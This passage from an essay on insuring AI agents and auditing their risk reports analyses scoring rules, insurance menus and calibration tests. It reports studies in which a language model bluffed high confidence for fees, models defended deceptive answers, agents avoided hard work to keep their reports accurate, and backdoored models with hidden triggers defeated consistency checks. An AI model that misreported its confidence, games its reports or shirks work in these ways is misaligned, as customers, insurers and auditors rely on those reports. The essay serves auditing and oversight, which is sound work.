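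Some insurers explicitly cover AI risks such as poor performance, false outputs and copyright infringement. Examples include Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies after agents from several developers broke into outside companies during tests. Most of those policies assume a specific security event, such as an intruder entering a system.

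A policy announced in November is closer to what the hosting firm needs. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes cover for businesses that use AI agents, available from January 1, 2027. The policy pays after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. It can cover the cost of investigating the incident, money lost through unapproved payments, and some claims by other people, including for property damage an agent causes. Whether a failed migration counts as an incident would depend on the exact wording. The announcement's examples don't include lost sales, which make up part of the hosting customer's $50,000 loss.

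Limits on AI insurance are still small for large companies. Trout and colleagues put the highest limit for standalone AI policies at $50 million, a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest users will need. They believe cover could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. There seems to be demand, since more than two-thirds of the business leaders in a survey they cite would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated AI cover. But an extra 10% would cover little of the added risk if that risk resembles the hosting firm's.

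### Whether the risk can be priced yet

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can work out how risky a particular AI company is, because they have struggled to do this for cybersecurity. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and is first author of the July 2026 blueprint, concedes much of this, since AI risks are new and change quickly, and most of the people who understand them work for the developers. He replies that insurers can still set useful prices from facts that are easy to check, such as the size of a company's operations and the industry it serves. A firm would then pay more for using AI more heavily or in riskier settings, though it wouldn't pay less for being careful. Insurers can also require specific precautions before they sell a policy, as many cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication.

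The history of other new risks gives each side some support. Trout finds that insurers have priced risks competently when they knew what could go wrong but not how often, and have failed badly when they hadn't thought of the danger at all. Cyber insurance also suggests that skill matters even in a young market. Trout and colleagues report that in 2020, during a surge of ransomware attacks, the share of premiums paid out in claims differed by 74 percentage points between the best and worst 25% of large US cyber insurers. Some of that gap could be luck, but they also credit the better insurers with choosing customers carefully and helping them prevent losses.

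Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can price an agent with a fixed kind of task and limited permissions, because its past jobs are comparable with its future ones. A general-purpose agent has no comparable history, and neither the insurer nor the customer could say which activities the premium covers. By this test, the hosting firm's agent is insurable as long as it only migrates databases, but the same model would not be insurable if a customer asked it to run the whole business.

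The case for rough prices seems stronger for ordinary failures, because an insurer can limit its losses from a wrong price and then correct it. Suppose the insurer believes the 2% report but caps its payout at $10,000 per failure. It charges $260 for an expected cost of $600, so it loses $340 a job instead of $1,700, or about $34,000 over the first 100 jobs. By then, about six migrations will have failed instead of the two it expected, and it can raise the price. The customer, however, would have to bear the other $40,000 of each loss.

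The doubts are more justified for failures that hit many customers at once. The insurer can't learn the chance of a bad model update from 100 jobs or several normal years, and the easily checked facts that Trout relies on are little help in estimating it. A low limit per job also helps less. Even with a limit of $10,000 per failure, the bad year in the earlier example would bring about 290 claims and cost $2.9 million, while 1,000 premiums at $780, the correct price with that limit, would bring in only $780,000.

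## Why a model or its operator would misreport, and contracts that remove the reason

An insurer with a 30% loading charges $65,000 × q to cover a failure that costs $50,000, where q is the reported risk. Suppose the hosting firm insures its customers' migrations and pays the premiums itself. The firm saves $650 for every percentage point it takes off the reported risk. Reporting 2% for a 6% risk saves $2,600 per migration, and if nothing else depends on the report, the firm does best by reporting zero.

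The firm can misreport without inventing a number, by asking three models and passing on the lowest estimate, or by trying several wordings of the question and keeping the most favorable answer. The agent can also learn to misreport without any plan to deceive. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study training that rewards a model both for accurate confidence and for getting permission to act. They prove that, under the Brier score and for a common family of training setups, this combined reward pushes an initially honest model toward higher confidence.

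### A penalty that competes with the premium

The auditor could try to keep the firm honest by charging it a penalty of S dollars times its Brier score. At a true risk of 6%, the firm's expected cost is

65,000q + S × [(q − 0.06)² + 0.0564].

This is lowest where 65,000 + 2S(q − 0.06) = 0, so the firm's best report is

q = 0.06 − 32,500/S.

| S | Best report for a 6% risk | Penalty if the migration fails |
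|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0% | $500,000 |
| $1.625 million | 4% | $1.5 million |
| $3.25 million | 5% | $2.9 million |
| $32.5 million | 5.9% | $28.8 million |

The Brier score is proper, which means that the firm would minimize its expected penalty by reporting its true estimate. But the firm also pays a premium that rises with the risk it reports, so it minimizes its total cost by reporting a lower number. Even to get a report of 4%, the auditor has to charge the firm $1.5 million for a failure that costs the customer $50,000. The insurer could refund the average penalty, about $92,000, on every job without changing which report is cheapest for the firm, but the firm would still need $1.5 million in cash after each failure.

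Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) point out in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that when the reporter's gain rises linearly with the report, the receiver can work out the true estimate from the report. With S at $1.625 million, the firm reports every risk as 2 percentage points lower than it is, so the insurer can charge 65,000 × (q + 0.02). The extra $1,300 is the same for every report, so the firm still reports 4% for its 6% risk and now pays the correct $3,900. This correction fails when reports reach zero, because the firm would report 0% for both a 1% risk and a 2% risk.

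A logarithmic penalty works better than the Brier penalty. If it is scaled so that the firm again reports 4% for a 6% risk, the firm pays about $400,000 after a failure, roughly a quarter of the Brier penalty. The firm would report 1.3% for a routine migration with a 2% risk and 12.4% for a difficult one with an 18% risk. It would never report zero, because the penalty after a failure would then be infinite, so the insurer could always work out the true risk from the report. But the insurer would have to know everything the firm gains from a low report, including any extra sales.

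### When the report decides whether the job goes ahead

A firm may also underreport risk to make a sale. Suppose the premium is fixed, the customer goes ahead only if the reported risk is 4% or less, and the firm earns $650 from each migration. With a Brier penalty of $1.625 million, reporting 4% for a 6% risk costs the firm 1,625,000 × 0.02² = $650 on average. The firm will therefore report 4% whenever the true risk is between 4% and 6%, and the customer will accept migrations it meant to refuse.

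Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the customer can't avoid this by making approval vary linearly with the report, since the best approval rule is never linear when perfect screening is possible. They recommend moving the cutoff instead. If the customer accepts only reports of 2% or less, a firm with a 4% job breaks even by claiming 2%, and a firm with a riskier job would lose money by doing so. The customer therefore accepts the jobs with a true risk below 4%, as it wanted. The reports are still false, though, because the firm reports 2% for a 3% risk. If the firm earns more than $2,600 a job, no cutoff works, because the firm would gain from getting a 4% job approved even if it had to report zero and take the penalty.

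Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, tries to restore honest reports by compensating the reporter. In his invented example, a mayor plans a ceremony in the park and asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the owner of a banquet hall, which gets the booking if rain looks likely. Boutilier shows that the forecaster has no reason to misreport if the payment for accuracy and the private gain add up to a proper score. The mayor can therefore offset the private gain with a payment and add an ordinary proper score.

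For the hosting firm, this could mean paying it $650 whenever a customer turns down a job because of the report. The firm would then earn the same either way, so even a small penalty would make honest reporting its most profitable choice. However, it would also have a reason to propose hopeless migrations to collect the $650. The payment also has to match the firm's real profit. If the profit is $900, the firm still gains $250 when the customer accepts, and with the same penalty it would report 4% for risks up to about 5.2%. Boutilier proves bounds on how far a reporter will stray from the truth when the other side knows its interests only roughly.

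### Choosing between options, and forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster with no stake in the decision can still gain by lying if its forecasts determine which outcome people observe. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but puts solar at only 1/3. The company pays the expert for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses.

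If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, where the expert cannot improve the forecast and so earns nothing. If the expert claims that wind is certain to fail, the company picks solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. Nobody ever tests the lie about wind, and the company has made the worse investment.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision maker can get fully honest forecasts for every option only by choosing each option with some probability, however small, and scaling up the score when an unlikely option is chosen. Suppose the hosting firm's customer could migrate all at once or in stages. In, say, one case in 100, the customer would have to use the method that looks worse and multiply the forecaster's score by 100. Few customers would accept a riskier migration to keep a forecaster honest. The customer could instead ask only which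 method is better and make the forecaster's pay depend on the result, but would then get a recommendation without a probability that a third party could price. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) offers another solution, in which several forecasters compete for the score.

A forecast can also change the probability of the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this doesn't happen, an assumption John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. Under the formula used for the readers' reaction, forecasts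 of 10%, 60% and 90% each lead to a run with exactly the predicted probability. But the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 100%, which raises the chance of a run to about 95%, so the AI scores best by making a run likely and slightly overstating its probability.

In simulations of forecasts that can influence the outcomes they predict, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no events, a specially designed score can make the error as small as one likes, provided the forecast's influence is limited. A hosting agent's report has some influence on the outcome, because an engineer who reads "2%" may skip a check.

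### Cheap talk and the Confidence Game

In most current uses of AI, nobody rewards a model or its operator for reporting confidence accurately. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and the receiver can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages carry less information as the two sides' interests diverge, until they carry none. If every hosting firm can claim a 2% risk for free and low claims win customers, sensible customers ignore the claim. The usual counterargument is that firms will report accurately to protect their reputations.

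*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tests that argument with a model and an experiment. A user has a task worth $1. Doing it herself takes effort worth $0.50 and always works. She can instead pay an AI agent $0.10, but the agent may fail. Only the agent knows whether the task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. The agent reports one of these two numbers to the user. She gains from delegating only if the chance of success is above 60%, so she would want to delegate only the easy tasks.

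The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic. An honest agent always reports the true number, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most fees. She also doesn't know whether the agent has high ability and finds 80% of tasks easy, or low ability and finds 20% easy. The game lasts two rounds, and she learns whether the agent succeeded only if she delegated.

Honest reporting can't last in this game. If the user believed that every agent told the truth, she would attribute a failure after a report of 85% to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail, and wouldn't think less of the agent. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim 85% and collect the fee without hurting its reputation. The user knows this, so she can't keep believing that every agent is honest.

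Reputation limits the bluffing only partly, and a good reputation can make bluffing safer. If the user delegates only after a high report and trusts the agent enough to forgive a failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would lose it the next job, it still always bluffs when the current fee matters enough, and otherwise it bluffs some of the time. For the hosting firm's customers, a long record of satisfied clients would therefore be weak evidence that today's 2% estimate is honest.

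### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025. They told it the true chance of success for each task, so any false report came from the incentives rather than a poor estimate. The test covered 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round, and produced 3,999 valid responses. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and reported 98% of the easy tasks correctly.

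In cases where the theory predicts that a strategic agent will always bluff, the model bluffed only 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. The rate also depended on the prompt. The 56% figure comes from a prompt that made the model work out the payoffs of both reports first, and other versions produced rates of up to 86%.

In a second experiment, the model answered math questions without being told its chance of success. The researchers asked each question once in the ordinary way and once as part of the game.

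| | Asked in the ordinary way | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Gap | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from the fall in accuracy, which the researchers couldn't explain. The more troubling result for an insurer is that stated confidence became only half as informative about which answers were wrong. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 100%.

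Arghal and colleagues calculated what a user would lose if agents behaved as the model did in the first experiment. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Knowing exactly how often the agent bluffed would let her recover less than a third of that loss. If a high-ability agent bluffs on 56% of its hard tasks, about 24% of the tasks with a high report will fail instead of 15%. An insurer could charge for the 24% failure rate but, like the user, couldn't tell the bluffs from the honest reports.

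The experiment covers one model, and the prompt told it that it was "strategic" and should maximize its payoff. It shows that a model can find and use a profitable bluff, but not that agents do so without such instructions. A formula stood in for the user, and the agent was paid even when it failed, with no penalty except a possible loss of future work. A hosting firm that had to compensate its customers would have more reason to be careful, but it could also put similar instructions in a system prompt that its customers never see.

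A report can mislead without containing a false probability. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked three open models how likely each of their answers was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. The models often said they could defend their deceptive answers more firmly than they believed them. When human readers compared pairs of deceptive answers, they were more inclined to follow the one with the higher defense rating in 78% of cases. A customer should therefore ask the agent how likely the migration is to fail, rather than how sure it is of its plan.

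### When the reporter gains by overstating the risk

Incentives can also make reports too cautious. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. Under a Brier-type payment, the honest report earns $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. A report of 50% earns $75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to get the certain $75. A hosting firm that fears a large penalty for a failure might likewise report 10% for a 6% risk, because the penalty shrinks as the reported risk rises. A designer who knows how much the reporter dislikes risk can adjust the payments to make honesty optimal again, but designers will rarely know this about a firm.

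In the Confidence Game, an agent may report low confidence on an easy task to avoid being delegated it, since it can't fail at a task it never does. In theory, this helps the agent only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest, and strategic agents who do it also report high confidence on some hard tasks. The language model reported low confidence on only about 2% of easy tasks, too few to test the theory.

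An agent can also keep its reports accurate by avoiding difficult work, which Lovén and colleagues call "conservative refusal". If the hosting firm lets its agent act alone only when the stated risk is below 4%, the agent might copy only the easy tables, accurately report a 1% risk, and leave the customer without the full migration it paid for.

Overstating risk also costs money. A customer told that a 6% risk is 20% would pay $5,000 for a rehearsal to avoid an expected loss of $3,000.

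### Bond ratings and rain forecasts

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and since the 1970s the borrowers have usually paid for the rating. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds from the 1970s. While Moody's charged borrowers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

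The best-known failure involved collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities built from pools of loans. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that Standard & Poor's put the five-year default risk of its top-rated CDOs at 0.12%, but about 28% defaulted. Much of that error probably came from models that underestimated how many loans could fail together, so it doesn't measure the effect of the fees. John Griffin and Dragon Tang give more direct evidence in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often gave the top rating to a larger share of a CDO than its own model supported. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later had the worst downgrades.

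Commercial weather forecasters have erred in the other direction, by overstating the chance of rain. According to Silver, when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time, while it rained about 20% of the time when the National Weather Service gave the same forecast. A study of local television stations in Kansas City found that it stayed dry on about a third of the days when forecasters had said rain was certain. Viewers get angrier when unexpected rain ruins a picnic than when they carry an umbrella they didn't need, so a broadcaster gains by exaggerating.

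The direction of the bias thus depends on who can reward or punish the reporter. When the hosting firm wants to win a sale or lower its premium, it has an incentive to understate risk, like a rating agency. If customers sued only over failures it hadn't warned them about, it would have an incentive to overstate risk, more like a broadcaster.

### A menu of premiums and deductibles

An insurer doesn't need a separate penalty large enough to outweigh the premium. As Boutilier's result implies, only the firm's total cost has to be a proper score, so the insurer can build the score into the contract. It can offer the firm a menu in which a lower reported risk brings a lower premium but a higher deductible:

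- premium = 500 + 100,000q²
- deductible = 50,000 − 200,000q

The menu covers reported risks from 0% to 25%, where the deductible reaches zero. If the true risk is p, the firm's expected cost is

500 + 100,000q² + p × (50,000 − 200,000q) = 500 + 50,000p − 100,000p² + 100,000(q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is a Brier penalty with S = $100,000. The firm therefore pays least when it reports the true risk (q = p). The table shows its choices when that risk is 6%.

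| Reported risk | Premium | Deductible | Firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $540 | $46,000 | $3,300 |
| 6% | $860 | $38,000 | $3,140 |
| 10% | $1,500 | $30,000 | $3,300 |

Reporting 2% saves the firm $320 in premium but adds $480 to the deductibles it expects to pay.

The menu also gives the firm a reason to check its agent's estimates. If the firm relays an honest but mistaken estimate of 2%, it loses $160 a job on average, or $160,000 over 1,000 migrations. Unlike the customer, the firm has the records it needs to find and correct the mistake.

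### What the menu demands

The firm must be able to pay its deductibles. At a reported 6%, it bears $38,000 of each $50,000 loss, or 76%. Suppose it has only $10,000 and would go bankrupt if it owed more. An honest report would cost it $860 + 0.06 × $10,000 = $1,460 on average, but a report of zero would cost only $1,100, so it would report zero. After a failure, the customer would then receive $10,000 from the firm and nothing from the insurer. The insurer could require a deposit, as the Agentic Risk Standard does, but with 100 migrations a month and a 30-day deadline for discovering failures, the firm would have about $3.8 million on deposit at any time. In a year when a bad model update caused 290 failures, its deductibles would total about $11 million.

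The firm must also be roughly indifferent to risk. A cautious firm might well report 10% instead of 6%, because doing so cuts its worst loss on a job by $8,000 for an average cost of $160. The insurer would then collect reports that look honest but are too high.

The insurer's profit falls as the risk rises. With honest reports, it earns 500 − 100,000p² dollars on each job before its own costs. It therefore earns $460 at a risk of 2% and $140 at 6%, but loses $2,740 at 18%. On the mix of 750 routine and 250 difficult migrations, it would lose $340,000 in total, and it would have to raise the fixed charge from $500 to $840 to break even.

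If the insurer charged exactly the expected claim for each contract, it would remove the subsidy, but firms would lose their reason to report honestly. The 2% contract covers $4,000 of a loss, so it would cost $80, and the 6% contract covers $12,000, so it would cost $720. A firm with a 6% risk would expect to pay $2,840 in premium and uncovered losses under the first contract and $3,000 under the second, so it would report 2%. To prevent this, the insurer has to charge more than the expected claim for the contracts meant for safe jobs.

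A risk-neutral firm would not buy those contracts for a job with a 6% risk, because it would expect to lose $3,000 without insurance, less than the $3,140 it pays under the menu. It would insure only jobs with a risk above about 7%, and the insurer loses money on all of those. The menu therefore works only if customers, a regulator or the insurer require the firm to cover every migration.

Finally, the reward for honesty is small. Reporting 2% instead of 6% costs the firm only $160, so it would still misreport if the lower number won it a sale worth $650. The insurer can strengthen the incentive by covering a narrower range of risks. With a deductible that falls from $50,000 to zero between 0% and 10%, and a premium of 500 + 250,000q², the same misreport would cost $400. That is still less than the sale is worth, so the insurer would also have to keep the firm from advertising which contract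 it chose.

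## Checking whether reports are honest and accurate

A menu of premiums and deductibles can give the hosting firm a reason to report accurately, but the insurer still has to check that the firm does. An auditor would check whether the reported risks match how often migrations fail and whether they match the agent's own estimates, and the two checks can give different results. The table shows four agents doing the same work, in which 2% of routine migrations and 18% of difficult ones fail.

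| Agent | Own estimates (routine, difficult) | Reports (routine, difficult) | Calibrated? | Sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2%, 18% | 2%, 18% | yes | yes |
| Mistaken | 0.67%, 6% | 0.67%, 6% | no | yes |
| Withholding | 2%, 18% | 6%, 6% | yes | no |
| Understating | 2%, 18% | 0.67%, 6% | no | no |

Comparing reports with outcomes shows that the mistaken agent's estimates are wrong, even though it reports them honestly. The same comparison doesn't catch the withholding agent. That agent hides which migrations are dangerous, but the 6% risk it reports matches the failure rate across all migrations.

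### How many outcomes the auditor needs

Suppose an agent reports 2% for every migration and the auditor suspects that the true risk is 6%. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting an accurate report, and an 80% chance of catching a false one. With the usual normal approximation, the number of migrations needed is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.06 × 0.94)) / (0.06 − 0.02)]² ≈ 116.

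The exact calculation gives 131 migrations, with the auditor rejecting the report if six or more fail. The firm completes 131 migrations in about six weeks, then has to wait 30 days for the last failures to show up. The auditor only has to choose between two figures, which takes far fewer migrations than the 540 needed to estimate the rate to within a third.

Rarer failures take much longer to check. Telling a failure rate of 0.02% from one of 0.06% requires about 12,000 migrations by the approximation and about 15,100 by the exact calculation, or more than 12 years of the firm's work.

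A record with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the risk is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that developers are often advised to test an AI system on 10 to 50 varied cases. An agent that passes all 50 could still have a failure risk of nearly 6%. To rule out a risk above 2% with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 150 successes in a row.

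These numbers hold only if failures are independent. If the correlation between failures is 0.05, the auditor can learn only as much about the long-run rate from the 131 outcomes as from 17 independent ones. Adding more migrations affected by the same shock never raises that equivalent number above 20.

The same assumption of independence can make a safeguard look much better than it is. Suppose the migration agent fails 6% of the time, and a second copy of the model, which also fails 6% of the time, checks its work. If the two failed independently, both would fail on only 0.36% of jobs. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 two-step tasks with different pairs of agents, including two copies of one Mistral model. When at least one of the two copies failed, both failed 90% of the time. At that rate, both would fail on about 5.7% of the migrations,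 so the check would barely reduce the 6% failure rate. Using a different model as the second agent reduced the overlap, but using one from a different company did not reduce it significantly further.

### Tests that stay valid while results come in

An auditor who planned to check the results after 131 migrations may want to check after 60 and stop if they are already bad. But each extra check raises the chance that bad luck will make an accurate report look false. In a simulation in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021), common tests with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly rejected the null hypothesis up to 15% of the time when the user could stop at any point.

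Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, avoid this problem with e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the forecasts are accurate. One way to build an e-value is to imagine the auditor betting against the agent. The auditor starts with $1 and stakes it on a 6% risk, at odds that would be fair if the risk were 2%. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.06 / 0.02 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.94 / 0.98 = 0.959. If the 2% report is right, the average multiplier is

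0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 1,

so the auditor can't expect to make money. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks. An auditor who does reach $20 can reject the report and stop, with the same 5% error rate as before.

For example, five failures in the first 50 migrations would turn the $1 into about $37. If the true risk is 6%, the auditor reaches $20 after about 130 migrations on average, though some audits would take much longer. The method also works when the agent reports a different risk for each migration, because the auditor can set new odds for every bet.

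Each bet is fair as long as the reported risk is right given everything that has happened so far, so failures don't have to be independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this property to certify groups of agents, and their false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* also lets the auditor choose the next case based on earlier results. An auditor who saw two very large databases fail could test more of them, but the result would apply only to very large databases.

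A firm may fix every kind of failure it finds in testing and still not know how often new kinds will appear. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next test reveals a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If five kinds of failure each occurred once in 500 trial migrations, the chance that the next migration fails in a new way is about 1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) replaces this estimate with an upper limit that stays valid while testing continues. The method again uses bets, here against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least, say, 1%. The bets earn money on every test that reveals no new kind of failure, and large enough winnings rule the claim out.

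Their limit was tighter on records of real coding sessions than a Good–Turing limit that is valid only if the data are checked once. The basic method assumes that the test jobs resemble the jobs the agent will do later. An extension allows for differences between the two, but the auditor must know what they are.

### Why a forecaster who knows nothing can pass

Even with an unlimited record of outcomes, a test can't always distinguish an expert from an impostor. The simplest test compares the average report with the overall failure rate. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a forecaster who passes it without knowing anything about the work. The forecaster reports 50% for the first migration. After that, the forecaster reports 0% whenever the past reports add up to more than the number of failures so far, and 100% whenever they add up to less.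 The total is never off by more than half a failure, so after 1,000 migrations and 60 failures, the reports add up to 59.5 or 60.5, even though they were useless to every customer.

A calibration test would catch this forecaster, because most of the migrations it gave a 100% chance of failure succeed. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who can randomize can pass the calibration test too, whatever the outcomes are. Without randomizing, the forecaster would fail the test if an opponent made every migration fail when the report was below 50% and succeed otherwise. Randomizing helps because the opponent has to fix the outcome before seeing the forecaster's randomly drawn report.

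One way to do this is to tally the failures at each level of reported risk. Unless some level is already exactly right, there will be two neighboring levels, such as 5% and 6%, where the lower one has had too many failures and the higher one too few. The forecaster chooses between these two at random, with the odds set so that the errors at the two levels nearly cancel on average, whether the migration fails or succeeds.

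A cleverer test of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves that if a test doesn't reject true probabilities, someone can produce forecasts that pass it on any sequence of outcomes without knowing those probabilities. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which picks the outcomes. A forecaster who knew Nature's odds could pass by reporting them. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, then implies that one randomized strategy does almost as well without knowing the odds.

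Olszewski and Sandroni extend this to tests that can reject a forecaster at any time, however long the record. If a true expert passes 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can pass with a probability arbitrarily close to 95%. This works only if the forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds of the auditor picking each test. The auditor must also treat every pattern of outcomes as possible and judge only the forecasts actually made.

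An auditor can try to change any of these conditions. Keeping the choice of test secret helps, because no single strategy passes every such test. Narrowing the range of possible risks may not help, because the result still holds if the auditor knows that every migration has a risk between, say, 1% and 20%.

Asking about events that haven't happened is more promising. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that an expert will probably pass and an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. Such tests require a complete theory, which gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. A human expert could hardly write that down, but an auditor could freeze a copy of an AI model and ask it about thousands of imagined histories. The 2008 paper leaves open how an auditor should best use the answers.

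Database failures don't come from an opponent, so the hosting firm wouldn't need any of these strategies. It could quote its average of 6% every time. But the theorems show that the auditor can't solve the problem just by making the calibration test stricter.

### What better scores and rival forecasters add

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that auditors should test expertise with the Brier score, which rewards both calibration and separating safe cases from risky ones. They also show that anyone can calibrate another forecaster's reports as results come in, by replacing each report with the failure rate so far among jobs that received the same report. If an agent reports 0.67% for routine migrations and 6% for difficult ones, but the actual failure rates are 2% and 18%, the insurer's corrected estimates will settle near the actual rates. In the long run, this method removes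 the Brier score's entire penalty for miscalibration, even if failure rates keep changing.

An insurer with enough past outcomes can therefore calibrate the estimates itself and rely on the agent only to sort jobs by risk. In a later paper, *Proper Calibeating* (2026), Foster and Hart prove that forecasts calibrated under the Brier score are also calibrated under every other bounded proper score, so an auditor who has confirmed calibration doesn't have to repeat the check for each customer's threshold. An advantage in sorting under the Brier score may not carry over to other scores.

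The auditor can also compare the agent with a benchmark by checking which gave the observed record a higher probability. If the benchmark reports 6% for every migration and the agent correctly reports 2% for some and 18% for others, the agent's probability for the record would be 20 times the benchmark's after about 90 migrations on average.

A forecaster should have to beat the benchmark by a wide margin, because even an ignorant forecaster can beat a known benchmark by a tiny amount. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows how. Ten migrations, for example, have 1,024 possible records of success and failure. The forecaster copies the benchmark's probabilities, picks one record at random, declares it impossible and spreads its probability over the rest. Unless that record occurs, the forecaster will have given the actual outcome a higher probability than the benchmark did, so it passes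 at least 99.9% of the time. Requiring it to beat the benchmark by a factor of 20 prevents this, because if the benchmark is right, nobody can do so more than 5% of the time.

Pomatto's solution is to limit which patterns of outcomes the auditor considers possible. The auditor then compares the forecaster with an imaginary one who starts out undecided among those patterns and learns from the data. This comparison can separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones, but only if the possible patterns differ enough from the imaginary forecaster's predictions.

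A real rival makes the auditor's job easier. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, prove that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed number of outcomes, even if the auditor knows nothing about the process in advance. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check whether each forecaster is still calibrated once the auditor takes the others' forecasts into account. This would expose the withholding agent, because the agent reports a 6% risk of failure for migrations that an informed rival puts at 18%, and 18% of them fail.

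Both methods work best if at least one rival is well informed. Two copies of the same model are poor rivals, because they are likely to miss the same warning signs.

### Comparing reports with and without stakes

If a rival shows that an agent's reports leave something out, the agent may not have known it. To test whether the agent is reporting sincerely, the auditor needs evidence of the agent's own estimate, such as the answer it gives when nothing depends on that answer. In the Confidence Game experiment, a model's stated confidence became only half as informative about its errors when its fees depended on the reports.

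The auditor could give the agent's migration plan to the same model in a new conversation, without any instructions about winning customers, and ask for the risk. If the new estimate is 18% and the customer was given 2%, the firm should have to explain the difference. A gap of a few points on one job means little, because rewording alone can move a model's confidence by 4 to 8 points. The auditor should use the same wording both times and average over many jobs.

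In a similar test on three open models, Asad and colleagues showed each model its own earlier answer in a new conversation, without the original instructions. The models still tended to rate their deceptive answers as unlikely to be true. These ratings distinguished deceptive answers from others with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the researchers had asked for a falsehood, and up to 0.89 when they hadn't.

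The check failed on some models trained to answer falsely whenever a hidden trigger appeared, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models rated their false answers as likely to be true. An operator that trained its agent to understate risk could produce the same result, and the auditor would then get the same false figure in both conversations.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, got much worse results when they asked models about their confidence. Across four families of open models, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, so the models tended to be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. They were most confident about plausible inventions, such as a nonexistent medical syndrome. The two studies are compatible if models can often recognize a falsehood they told under pressure but can't recognize an invention they mistake for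 knowledge. In that case, asking again would help find lies but not honest mistakes.

Mason and Anand also prove that someone who sees only a model's text, and lacks the resources to check the facts, can't reliably tell knowledge from plausible invention. This result applies to a customer reading a risk report before a migration, but less to the auditor, who will know within 30 days whether the migration failed.

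### Looking for an estimate inside the model

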